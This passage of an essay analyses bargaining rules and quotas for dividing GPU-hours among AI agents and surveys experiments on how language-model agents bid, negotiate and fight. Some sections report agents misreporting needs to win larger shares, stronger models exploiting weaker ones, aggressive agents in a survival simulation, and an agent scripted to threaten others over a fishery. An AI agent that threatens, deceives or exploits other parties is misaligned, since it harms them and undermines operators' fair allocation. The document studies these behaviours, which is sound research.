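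The problem is also unsolved when agents can't pay one another. The ROSE method then compares their gains in an invented currency, and several outcomes can qualify as ROSE points. Each point is at least as good for both agents as tossing a coin to decide who gets their favourite deal. Diffractor suggests that the agents bargain over which point to choose, with a fallback that guarantees each agent at least what it would get from its worst ROSE point. Each round of bargaining should leave less to argue about, but a commenter objects that a stubborn agent could still threaten to destroy everything over the last small difference.

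A useful property of ROSE points is that worsening an agent's fallback doesn't move the ROSE point if that fallback wasn't limiting what the other agent could demand. Suppose the fallbacks are 300 hours for A and 100 for B, and A can't use more than 800 of the 1,000 hours. A's best deal gives A 800 hours and B 200, and B's best deal gives A 300 and B 700. The ROSE point is halfway between them, at 550 hours for A and 450 for B. If A could cut B's fallback to zero, Nash bargaining would raise A's share from 600 hours to 650. The ROSE point would stay the same, because A's best deal already leaves B with more than B's original fallback.

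### The baker's problem

The ROSE value can also fail to reward useful work. In a commenter's example, Bob has baked bread that he can either give to Alice or throw away, so she needs to pay him only one cent for it, even if the ingredients cost him a dollar.

The commenter points out that Bob could phone Alice before he bakes. If she will definitely want the bread, she would agree to pay $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she could pay $1.01 whether or not she does, or $2.02 only if she does. These payments cover Bob's costs but leave him almost no profit, and the arrangement works only if he and Alice can make a binding agreement before he starts.

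An AI agent that prepares a dataset for others would be in the same position as the baker. If it has no use for the data itself, the ROSE value gives it almost nothing once it has done the work. The same feature helps against the official in Kohlberg and Neyman's example, who gets half of the projects' value under their formula but almost nothing under the ROSE value. The baker and the official can both withhold something that others want, and the rule doesn't account for the fact that only the baker paid to produce it.

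### Guaranteed quotas

An operator can reduce the scope for threats without changing the bargaining rule. Suppose A and B are equally strong, and the operator guarantees each of them 400 hours that a fight can't affect. They then contest only the remaining 200 hours, a fifth of the total. With the raffle formula, each agent's arming falls from 250 hours to 50 under the proportional power rule, and from 150 to 30 under Nash bargaining with conflict as the fallback. A fight would destroy 80 hours instead of 400.

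Many schedulers already work in a similar way. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a talk on fair scheduling by Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, describes a standard method called max-min fairness. Each of n users can have at least 1/n of a resource, and anything a user doesn't need goes to the others. With only one resource, users can't gain by asking for more than they need.

Real jobs need several resources at once, such as processors and memory. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. An agent's dominant resource is the one it needs most of, as a fraction of the total supply. Dominant resource fairness gives every agent the same share of its dominant resource and makes that share as large as possible.

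*Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness* (Parkes, Procaccia and Shah, 2015) works through an example with 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent 2's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Agent 1's dominant resource is memory, since each task uses 2/9 of the memory but only 1/9 of the processors. Agent 2's dominant resource is processors, since each task uses 1/3 of them.

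If agent 1 runs y tasks and agent 2 runs z, equal dominant shares require 2y/9 = z/3. The processors limit y + 3z to at most 9. The largest solution is y = 3 and z = 2, which gives each agent two thirds of its dominant resource and leaves 4 GB of memory unused.

Dominant resource fairness also satisfies a condition called the sharing incentive, which says that every agent should do at least as well as it would with an equal part of every resource. Half the cluster would be 4.5 processors and 9 GB, enough for 2.25 of agent 1's tasks or 1.5 of agent 2's. (The example allows fractions of a task.) We can compare this with two other ways to improve on an equal split when the agents can't pay each other:

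| Method | Agent 1's tasks | Agent 2's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split without trade | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| Nash bargaining with the equal split as fallback | 3.38 | 1.88 |
| Trade in a competitive market | 4.09 | 1.64 |

All three alternatives are better for both agents than the equal split. In this example, the market gives the same result as proportional fairness, but agents can gain by misreporting their needs. If agent 2 claims that each task needs 2 GB, it can run 1.8 tasks under the market instead of 1.64, but it gains nothing from the same lie under dominant resource fairness.

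This protection can reduce total utility. Parkes and colleagues show that with m resources, dominant resource fairness can produce only about 1/m of the highest possible total utility. The same problem affects every method that satisfies the sharing incentive.

Quotas also work less well when agents can't divide their tasks. If A has a job that needs 800 hours, a quota of 500 is worthless to A unless it can get another 300. Parkes and colleagues prove that when tasks are indivisible, no method can be efficient, satisfy the sharing incentive and prevent agents from gaining by lying. Their own method has the first two properties, but agents can gain by lying. It hands out the resources for one task at a time, each time keeping the largest share held by any agent as small as possible.

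### Data and tasks

A right of access is the equivalent of a quota for data. If the operator gives both agents in the earlier dataset example permanent access, each has a fallback of 7 and neither can threaten to withhold the data. If one agent has exclusive rights, it can charge the other for access and threaten to end that access later, unless the agreement rules this out.

Free access for everyone would bring back the baker's problem, because agents would have little reason to collect data. An operator could instead set a price in advance that covers the cost of collection and guarantee access to anyone who pays. The operator would have to estimate that cost, and the collector would have a reason to exaggerate it.

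For indivisible tasks, an operator can use a queue or a lottery. A queue gives each agent a claim to the next task in turn. But an agent could delay its rivals by filling the queue with its own requests, so the operator needs to limit how many places each agent can hold.

Waldspurger and Weihl, in *Lottery Scheduling*, use random draws to control how fast different computations run. In such a system, agents hold tickets, and the scheduler gives each slot to the holder of a randomly drawn ticket. An agent with 60% of the tickets gets about 60% of the slots in the long run. The same method can assign tasks, as long as the operator enforces the result.

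### Who enforces the quotas, and who sets them?

If nobody enforces the quotas, they are just another proposed division, and an agent may fight over the whole cluster if it expects to get more that way.

An operator that controls the hardware can usually keep threats out of the division. According to *The Case for Time-Shared Computing Resources* (2025), cloud customers typically do not share computing resources. Providers have largely phased out time-sharing to improve performance, security and predictability, and because hardware has become cheaper. If computing resources became scarcer, providers might have to share them again.

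A quota protects only the resource it covers. An agent with guaranteed GPU-hours can still lose work if a rival deletes its files or overloads a shared network. The operator therefore needs to protect storage and communication too, or agents will target those with their threats.

Agents may also disagree about how large the quotas should be. Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2014), in *Fair allocation of disputed properties*, study cases in which agents' total claims to several goods can exceed the supply. They treat assigning individual rights as a separate step in the allocation, which makes it clear where the dispute is but doesn't settle it.

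If agents can influence the operator, they could spend as much on winning larger quotas as they would have spent on arming. For example, if the operator sets quotas for ten days and each agent's quota is proportional to the hours it spends on influence, A and B would each spend 2,500 hours under the raffle formula. They would spend the same amount on ten days of arming under the proportional power rule.

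Basing quotas on past use creates a different problem, because users can inflate their use to get more. Ghodsi and colleagues describe a search company that gave users dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough. Some users ran pointless loops to meet the target. At a cloud provider with separate quotas for two types of work, map and reduce, users found the map quota low and ran map work in reduce slots. Equal quotas per agent remove these incentives but create a reason to have more agents.

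### Extra agents and extra quotas

With a single resource and an equal quota for each agent, an owner with nine agents gets 900 of the 1,000 hours, and a rival with one agent gets 100. None of the nine has to lie about its needs or threaten anyone.

Dominant resource fairness has the same weakness. If agent 1's owner in the earlier example adds an identical agent, the formula gives each of the three agents about 46% of its dominant resource. The owner can then run 4.15 tasks instead of 3, and the rival can run only 1.38 instead of 2, less than it could with half the cluster. With ten identical agents in total, the owner could run only slightly more, 4.43 tasks, but the rival would be down to about 0.30.

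The unit that the scheduler counts therefore matters. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for the cluster scheduler Kube-Batch, describes calculating a share for each job, so an owner could get more by splitting one job into several unless the system has other limits.

It is better to count owners than agents, as under Nash's rule. Each owner gets one quota and can divide it among any number of agents. Waldspurger and Weihl offer a way to do this with separate currencies for different groups of tickets. If each owner issues tickets in its own currency and the scheduler fixes that currency's total value, issuing more tickets only lowers the value of each one. An owner that creates ten more agents then takes hours from its existing agents, not from its rivals.

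This works only if the operator knows who owns each agent. A company can usually tell which of its teams started an agent on its own cluster. On the open internet, an owner could register agents under different names, and checking who owns each one may be harder than enforcing the quotas.

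## How do language-model agents divide resources in experiments?

Most of the predictions so far come from theory or experiments with people. Language-model agents may behave differently, and researchers have recently begun to study how they bid, bargain and fight. We can learn more about the two families of rules from experiments with a clear disagreement point that the agents can change. Comparisons with the Nash bargaining solution are illustrative calculations unless attributed to a named study.

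### Bidding for shares

The Kelly mechanism, named after the mathematician Frank Kelly, divides a resource in proportion to bids. Each agent pays its bid, and agent i gets the fraction

xᵢ/(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

where xᵢ is its own bid. If A bids 30 and B bids 10, A gets 750 of the 1,000 GPU-hours. The mechanism is fully efficient if agents take the price per hour as given. If they allow for the effect of their own bids on the price, efficiency can fall, but not below three quarters of the maximum.

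This is the raffle formula with bids in place of arming. If two agents each value the whole resource at 2 and care only about one round, each should bid 0.5, a quarter of its value, just as A and B each spend 250 hours on arming under the proportional power rule when the cluster is worth 1,000. Unlike arming, the bids are not wasted, because they go to the operator, and no agent can start a fight. Experiments with this mechanism can still show whether language models avoid a costly race in which their efforts cancel out.

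In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) ran the mechanism with agents based on Gemini Pro. When they told the agents to maximise their payoff in the current round only, repeated play led to the Nash equilibrium, with a net payoff of 0.5 each. When they told the agents to maximise their total payoff over many rounds, the agents changed their actions very slowly, and the results depended on their partly random first moves.

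A longer prompt had a very different effect. It included an explanation that all the agents could keep their shares and pay less if they lowered their bids by the same factor, along with advice to signal cooperation with a low bid, match low bids and punish high ones. In three trials of ten rounds, two agents lowered their bids until their joint payoff was close to the maximum. At one point agent 1 had cut its bid to 0.1 and agent 2 to 0.2. Agent 1 got only a third of the resource, but its net payoff rose from 0.50 to about 0.57. It kept its bid at 0.1 because it expected agent 2 to match it, which would give them about 0.90 each.

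The researchers conclude that the agents tend to cooperate when they know that the game has many rounds and isn't zero-sum. But the prompt contained the cooperative strategy, so the result mainly shows that the agents can follow it. With more than two agents, cooperation also depended on each agent seeing what each of the others did. Agents that saw only the total acted erratically, although the total is all an agent needs to work out its own payoff.

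In a second game, each agent chose a quantity, and a larger total reduced what both earned per unit. The researchers made one agent's opponent overproduce for a round, and the agent responded by raising its own quantity from 3.75 to 5. Its most profitable response would have been about 4.69. The extra output beyond that reduced its own profit by about 0.1 units and the opponent's by about 1.8. Variable-threat bargaining rewards threats like this, which hurt the opponent much more than the agent making them. The agent cooperated again as soon as the opponent cut its output, but stopped cooperating as the game approached its end. Agents also became selfish when their valuations were very different.

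Yao and colleagues compared the results with the Nash equilibrium and the highest total payoff, not with the Nash bargaining solution. The Kelly mechanism has no disagreement point, because agents cannot refuse the division. Nash bargaining and the proportional power rule would both give two identical agents half each, so we can't infer from equal shares which rule the agents would prefer.

### Conflicting plans for a power grid

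In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources* (Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026), a cost agent and a resilience agent, both based on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, had to agree on settings for the diesel generators and batteries they shared on a simulated power grid. At the hour the researchers chose, the cost agent wanted to run the generators and discharge the batteries, while the resilience agent wanted to save fuel and charge the batteries.

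The agents tried negotiating directly, negotiating through a mediator agent, and sending proposals to a program that calculated a weighted average. An agent's weight is the distance between its first proposal and the last compromise, divided by the distance between its current proposal and that compromise. An agent that has halved its distance has a weight of 2, while one that hasn't moved has a weight of 1. This rewards agents for making concessions, which is almost the opposite of a threat-advantage rule.

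The table shows the average results of 20 trials, where 1 is the best possible outcome for an agent and 0 is the worst.

| Method | Cost agent | Resilience agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Mediator agent | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Weighted-average program | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Midpoint of the first proposals | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Direct negotiation produced efficient outcomes, but they varied most between trials and often favoured one agent. The more structured methods produced less efficient outcomes, but these were more consistent between trials and more equal between agents within each trial.

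By a rough measure, direct negotiation came closest to the Nash solution. If we take the midpoint as the fallback and multiply the average gains, direct negotiation scores 0.017, the program 0.008 and the mediator 0.001. The researchers did not calculate the Nash solution themselves.

The midpoint may not be the right fallback, though. If the agents using the program didn't agree within ten rounds, its last weighted average took effect. The cost agent's published instructions instead included a warning that it would "not be considered in the future" if the talks failed, but no payoff for this. In one trial, the resilience agent grew less flexible over time because it would not let the batteries discharge, and the program had to decide. An agent could hold out in this way but could not damage the other's equipment or plans.

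### Trading chips

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a game with a much clearer fallback, because a player that makes no trades keeps its starting chips and nobody can take them away. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents each to everyone, and each player has private values between 10 cents and $1 for the other colours. The players take turns proposing trades, making nine proposals in total.

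The researchers recruited 216 people for the game, then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian agent (a statistical program written for this game). They measured each group's gains as a percentage of the highest total gain possible without leaving anyone worse off than at the start. Bayesian agents reached 74–80%, people and GPT-4o 54–69%, and Gemini 42–45%.

People and GPT-4o got similar totals in different ways. People usually asked for about as many chips as they offered. The language models often offered more chips than they requested, sometimes up to five for one, and other copies of the same model usually accepted. The models also committed chips early and couldn't make better trades later. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered, and other players often refused.

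Qian and colleagues did not compare the divisions with the Nash solution, although the fallback makes the comparison possible. Suppose only two players trade, and blue chips are worth 20 cents to one and 90 cents to the other. The Nash solution is to swap ten blue chips for ten green ones, so that the seller of the blue chips gains $3 and the buyer gains $4. Splitting the $7 equally would take 11 green chips, one more than the buyer has.

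Every group contained only one type of player, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a generous language model traded with an aggressive Bayesian agent. The models also date from 2024. The researchers tried two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but these could not reliably propose valid trades.

### Choosing which model will negotiate

An owner might choose a tougher model if it gets more from generous ones. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, a 2025 workshop paper by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, analyses this kind of choice for models that negotiate over a set of items. The researchers use the models' performance against each other to estimate a "meta-game" in which each model is one strategy, then look for equilibria in it.

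Suppose owners can choose a generous or a tough model to bargain over the 1,000 GPU-hours, with these invented results:

| Own model | Hours against a generous model | Hours against a tough model |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 500 | 300 |
| Tough | 700 | 200 |

If every owner chose a generous model, any one of them could gain 200 hours by switching to a tough one. If every owner chose a tough model, any one of them could gain 100 hours by switching to a generous one. In a stable mix, one third of the owners choose the generous model and two thirds choose the tough one. Each owner can then expect about 367 hours, much less than the 500 they would get if all of them chose generous models.

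This kind of equilibrium describes which models owners would choose, and it need not match the Nash bargaining solution. It is useful because owners who are free to replace an agent may soon do so, even if it performs well against copies of itself.

### Negotiating over agent protocols

Agents from different companies increasingly communicate through shared standards, such as Google's Agent2Agent protocol. These standards cover how to send messages but don't ensure that a negotiation is efficient or fair. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) tested whether stricter message rules would help.

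In the main task, two agents divide 100 units each of two goods, A and B. Agent 1 gets 2 points for each unit of A and 1 for each unit of B, and agent 2 has the opposite preferences. If each agent takes the good it prefers, they get 400 points in total. If they split both goods equally, they get only 300, or 75% of the maximum. The experiment used two fairly small models, with 30 trials in each condition.

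| Negotiation | Average efficiency of deals, Llama 3.1 8B | Average efficiency of deals, Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation | 75% | 76% |
| Set message format | 76% | 84% |
| Set format, with software that checks each message | 78% | 83% |

The agents almost always reached a deal, but in free conversation their deals were only about as efficient as splitting both goods equally. Using a set format instead helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades but did little for the smaller model. Checking the messages made the results more consistent for both models.

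If the agents reach no deal, both get zero. The Nash solution is then also to give each agent all of the good it prefers, because the product of their points is 200 × 200 = 40,000, compared with 22,500 for an equal split. But the researchers measured only the total points. If agent 1 got all of A and half of B, the total would be 350 points, an efficiency of 87.5%, although agent 1 would have 250 points and agent 2 only 100.

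Another experiment used a sealed-bid auction in which the highest of three bidders wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder cannot gain by misreporting its value. The agent that valued the item most, at 90, always won. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 in all 30 trials, but Llama 3.1 did so only once, with bids between 75 and 100. A rule that makes honesty the best policy therefore doesn't guarantee that every model will be honest under it.

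A third task required three agents to agree on who would do each of five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 trials. Albayaydh and Zhao attribute the failures to the strict message format and the need for all three agents to agree on exactly the same assignment within six rounds. The model's small size may also have contributed. The result is therefore weak evidence of how better agents would divide tasks.

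### Do agents reach the Nash solution?

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has language models bargain over a price and compares the results with the Nash solution. An earlier study made this comparison for a trained diffusion model's proposals, but that model did not negotiate with anyone. When a sale is worth making, the Nash solution is the price halfway between the buyer's and the seller's values, because neither side gains anything if they fail to agree.

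The table shows how far the average price was from that midpoint, as a percentage of the surplus. Negative numbers favour the buyer.

| Model | Both informed | Only the buyer uninformed | Only the seller uninformed | Both uninformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.9 | −21.0 | +18.2 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.4 | −21.2 | +14.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.9 | −16.9 | +12.6 | +1.0 |
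| GPT-5.5 | −0.1 | −9.2 | +16.6 | +6.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | −6.8 | −8.3 | +15.1 | +9.6 |

All five models came close to the Nash price when both sides knew both the buyer's and the seller's values. When only one side lacked this information, that side got the better price. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, an uninformed buyer got about 71% of the surplus. Perhaps an agent that knows both values aims for a fair price, while an uninformed one tries to get a good price for itself.

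These prices are the best evidence that current language-model agents can reach the Nash solution, but they leave out negotiations that ended without a sale. The agents may just be splitting the difference between the two values out of habit, which would also produce the Nash price.

A stricter test would be to improve one side's fallback and check whether its share rises by half as much. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares four language models with people in negotiations over a house, varying the time pressure and each side's best alternative to a deal. It reports that people adapted smoothly to the situation, while the models made offers at the extremes of the range that both sides could accept, whatever their leverage. Agents can make extreme offers and still settle in the middle, so this doesn't contradict the car prices. But it suggests that agents left to haggle may not respond to the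 disagreement point as Nash's formula requires.

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) offers a possible reason. Its agents could usually say what the other side wanted, but they didn't reliably use this to trade one concession for another. Opening offers and small local compromises had more influence on the outcome. A designer who wants the Nash solution may therefore do better to calculate it with software than to rely on the agents to find it.

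### Stronger models and better bargainers

An agent can get a larger share through bargaining skill or threat advantage. In the earlier example, with fallbacks of 300 hours for A and 100 for B, Nash's rule gives A 600 hours. If A gets 700 because it argues well, the extra hours come from bargaining skill, and the fallbacks stay the same. A has a threat advantage if it gets 615 because it can threaten to flood the queue, which changes the fallback.

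Experiments with unequal models have mostly measured skill. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 5,000 games with over 30 models and groups of up to ten agents. The agents allocated items, bargained over treaties or decided how to spend a shared budget. More capable agents increased total gains, but they also took more from weaker ones. Differences in capability mattered less in the treaty game than in the other two, so the structure of a negotiation can partly protect a weaker agent. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) also found that some leading models consistently exploited weaker ones.

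Bargaining skill can come from training in negotiation as well as from general capability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters that was trained to negotiate obtained more than twice as much surplus as much larger models, including GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. An owner with few resources might therefore be able to train a very effective bargainer.

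A few words in the prompt can change the division. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied bargaining between the two sides of a supply chain, with private information. The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations but took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. The delay wasted 21–34% of the possible surplus, depending on the cost of waiting. The company that made the model was a better predictor of who gained than the model's capability.

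The division depended most on how patient the prompt told an agent to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation the researchers could explain. In the alternating-offers model, an agent gets more if it loses less from delay. But the owner of a language-model agent can tell it to act patiently, however much the owner would actually lose from delay. The best level of patience depended on the language model and which side it represented, so more patience wasn't always better.

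This matters for both families of rules. If agents negotiate freely, a skilled agent can move the division away from the Nash solution without threats. A skilled agent could also persuade others that it is stronger than it is, which would help it most under the proportional power rule. The experiments with unequal models don't test such exaggeration, because they didn't include a probability of winning a fight that agents could overstate.

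### Agents that can attack or punish

In Chupilkin's *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two agents chose at the same time in each round whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The agents knew only how the outcomes ranked, from best to worst: attacking while the other did nothing, peace, both attacking, and being attacked while doing nothing. Chupilkin ran 20 games in each setting with each of four models: GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

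| Setting | Games that ended in an attack | Average peaceful rounds before an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three agents | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two agents that know there are ten rounds | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two agents that can send public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

Chupilkin concludes that communication reduces conflict by letting agents signal their intentions and reciprocate. This explanation is incomplete, because nearly all the attacks came in the first round and agents could read messages only from the second. Most of the reduction therefore happened before any agent had read a message. Agents may have been more peaceful because they expected to communicate, or simply because the prompt mentioned messages.

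These attack rates are poor estimates of how often agents would fight over a cluster. The payoffs reward an agent for attacking first, and there is nothing to divide, so neither agent can make an offer that would remove the other's reason to attack. The agents also can't arm themselves. Attack rates varied greatly between models, so an average across four of them is hard to apply to any particular agent.

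*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed up to 60 agents in a simulated world where they could share limited energy or attack one another. Over 1,000 steps, only GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved aggressively. This is further evidence that aggression varies by model, but the simulation had no agreed rule for dividing the energy.

*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing threats over a shared resource. In one of its simulations, four agents discuss how many fish to catch from a common stock, which runs out if they take too much. The researchers gave one agent a plan for uncooperative behaviour, such as threatening the others into accepting worse terms or punishing those that broke the rules. A separate model revised the plan after each turn.

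With GPT-4.1-mini, groups without a badly behaved agent kept the stock going for all 12 rounds. In groups with one, the stock lasted 5.2 rounds on average across all types of bad behaviour, and the average catch per agent fell from 120 to 48. Greed and moving first caused the fastest collapses, threats were less destructive, and punishment did the least damage because the agent punished others only after they had taken too much.

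The paper's summary describes cooperative groups as perfectly stable, but this was true only of the two GPT models. Groups of cooperative Mistral 7B agents always exhausted the stock, even without a hostile agent. The researchers also averaged the catch over all four agents, so the figures don't show whether the threatening agent got a larger share. Because that agent's behaviour came from a plan, the experiment can't show how often agents would choose to make threats.

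In the surrogate-goal experiment by Oesterheld and colleagues, models chose how to respond to threats, but no agent chose which threats to make.

### What would a direct test look like?

None of these experiments assigns Nash bargaining and a threat-advantage rule to matched groups of agents and then measures arming and open conflict. The evidence so far mostly covers how well agents bargain when their fallbacks are fixed, or how often they attack when they have nothing to divide. A direct test would combine bargaining over a resource with the option to attack, and the running example provides most of what such a test needs.

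Each pair of agents would use the same model and the same prompt, apart from the rule, which the researchers would assign at random. A round would have four steps:

1. Each agent receives 300 GPU-hours of its own and privately chooses how many to spend on arming.
2. Software calculates each agent's chance of winning with the raffle formula, then divides the 1,000 contested hours by the assigned rule.
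3. Each agent accepts the division or starts a fight.
4. A fight destroys 400 hours, and a random draw with the calculated odds decides who gets the other 600.

The earlier arming calculations give predictions for three groups. Equally strong agents should each spend 250 hours on arms under the proportional power rule, 150 under Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs, and none under Nash bargaining with an equal, enforced fixed fallback. The operator would prevent fights in the fixed-fallback group, so that group can only provide evidence about arming. A fourth group could test whether unarmed agents stay at peace under an equal split without enforcement, when one of them could win by spending a single hour on arms.

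Changing the destruction share would test why the proportional power rule and Nash bargaining over conflict payoffs produce different results. As fights become more destructive, arming should fall only under Nash bargaining. When fights destroy nothing, the two rules are identical, so if agents still arm less under Nash bargaining, they may be responding to the rule's description instead of its incentives.

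When the software knows the true odds, neither of these two rules gives an agent a reason to fight. To test how well each rule prevents fights, the researchers could give the software a slightly wrong estimate while the agents know the true odds. Nash bargaining should then lead to fewer fights because it tolerates larger errors. The researchers could also sell the agents a tool whose only effect is to harm the other side if talks fail, and test whether total spending is higher under Nash bargaining, as in the earlier example.

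The software sets the shares in these versions, so bargaining skill can't affect them. To measure skill separately, the researchers could let agents negotiate freely in four types of pair:

| | Equal chances of winning | Unequal chances of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | Baseline | Effect of threat advantage |
| Stronger and weaker model | Effect of skill | Both effects together |

Because a model may react to words such as "attack" and "weapon" as much as to the payoffs, half the groups could read a version that uses "priority effort" and "contested access" instead. Each agent should also answer a few questions about the rules first, so that the researchers can tell whether an agent that doesn't attack is peaceful or has misunderstood the rules.

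Chupilkin's 80 games per setting would usually be enough to detect a fall in the rate of fighting from 65% to 42.5%. Detecting a fall from 65% to 50% would take about 170 games per rule, by a standard calculation. But even thousands of games with one model would provide evidence about only that model. Since models differ so much in how often they attack, it would be better to run a few hundred games with each of many models and repeat the test when new ones come out.
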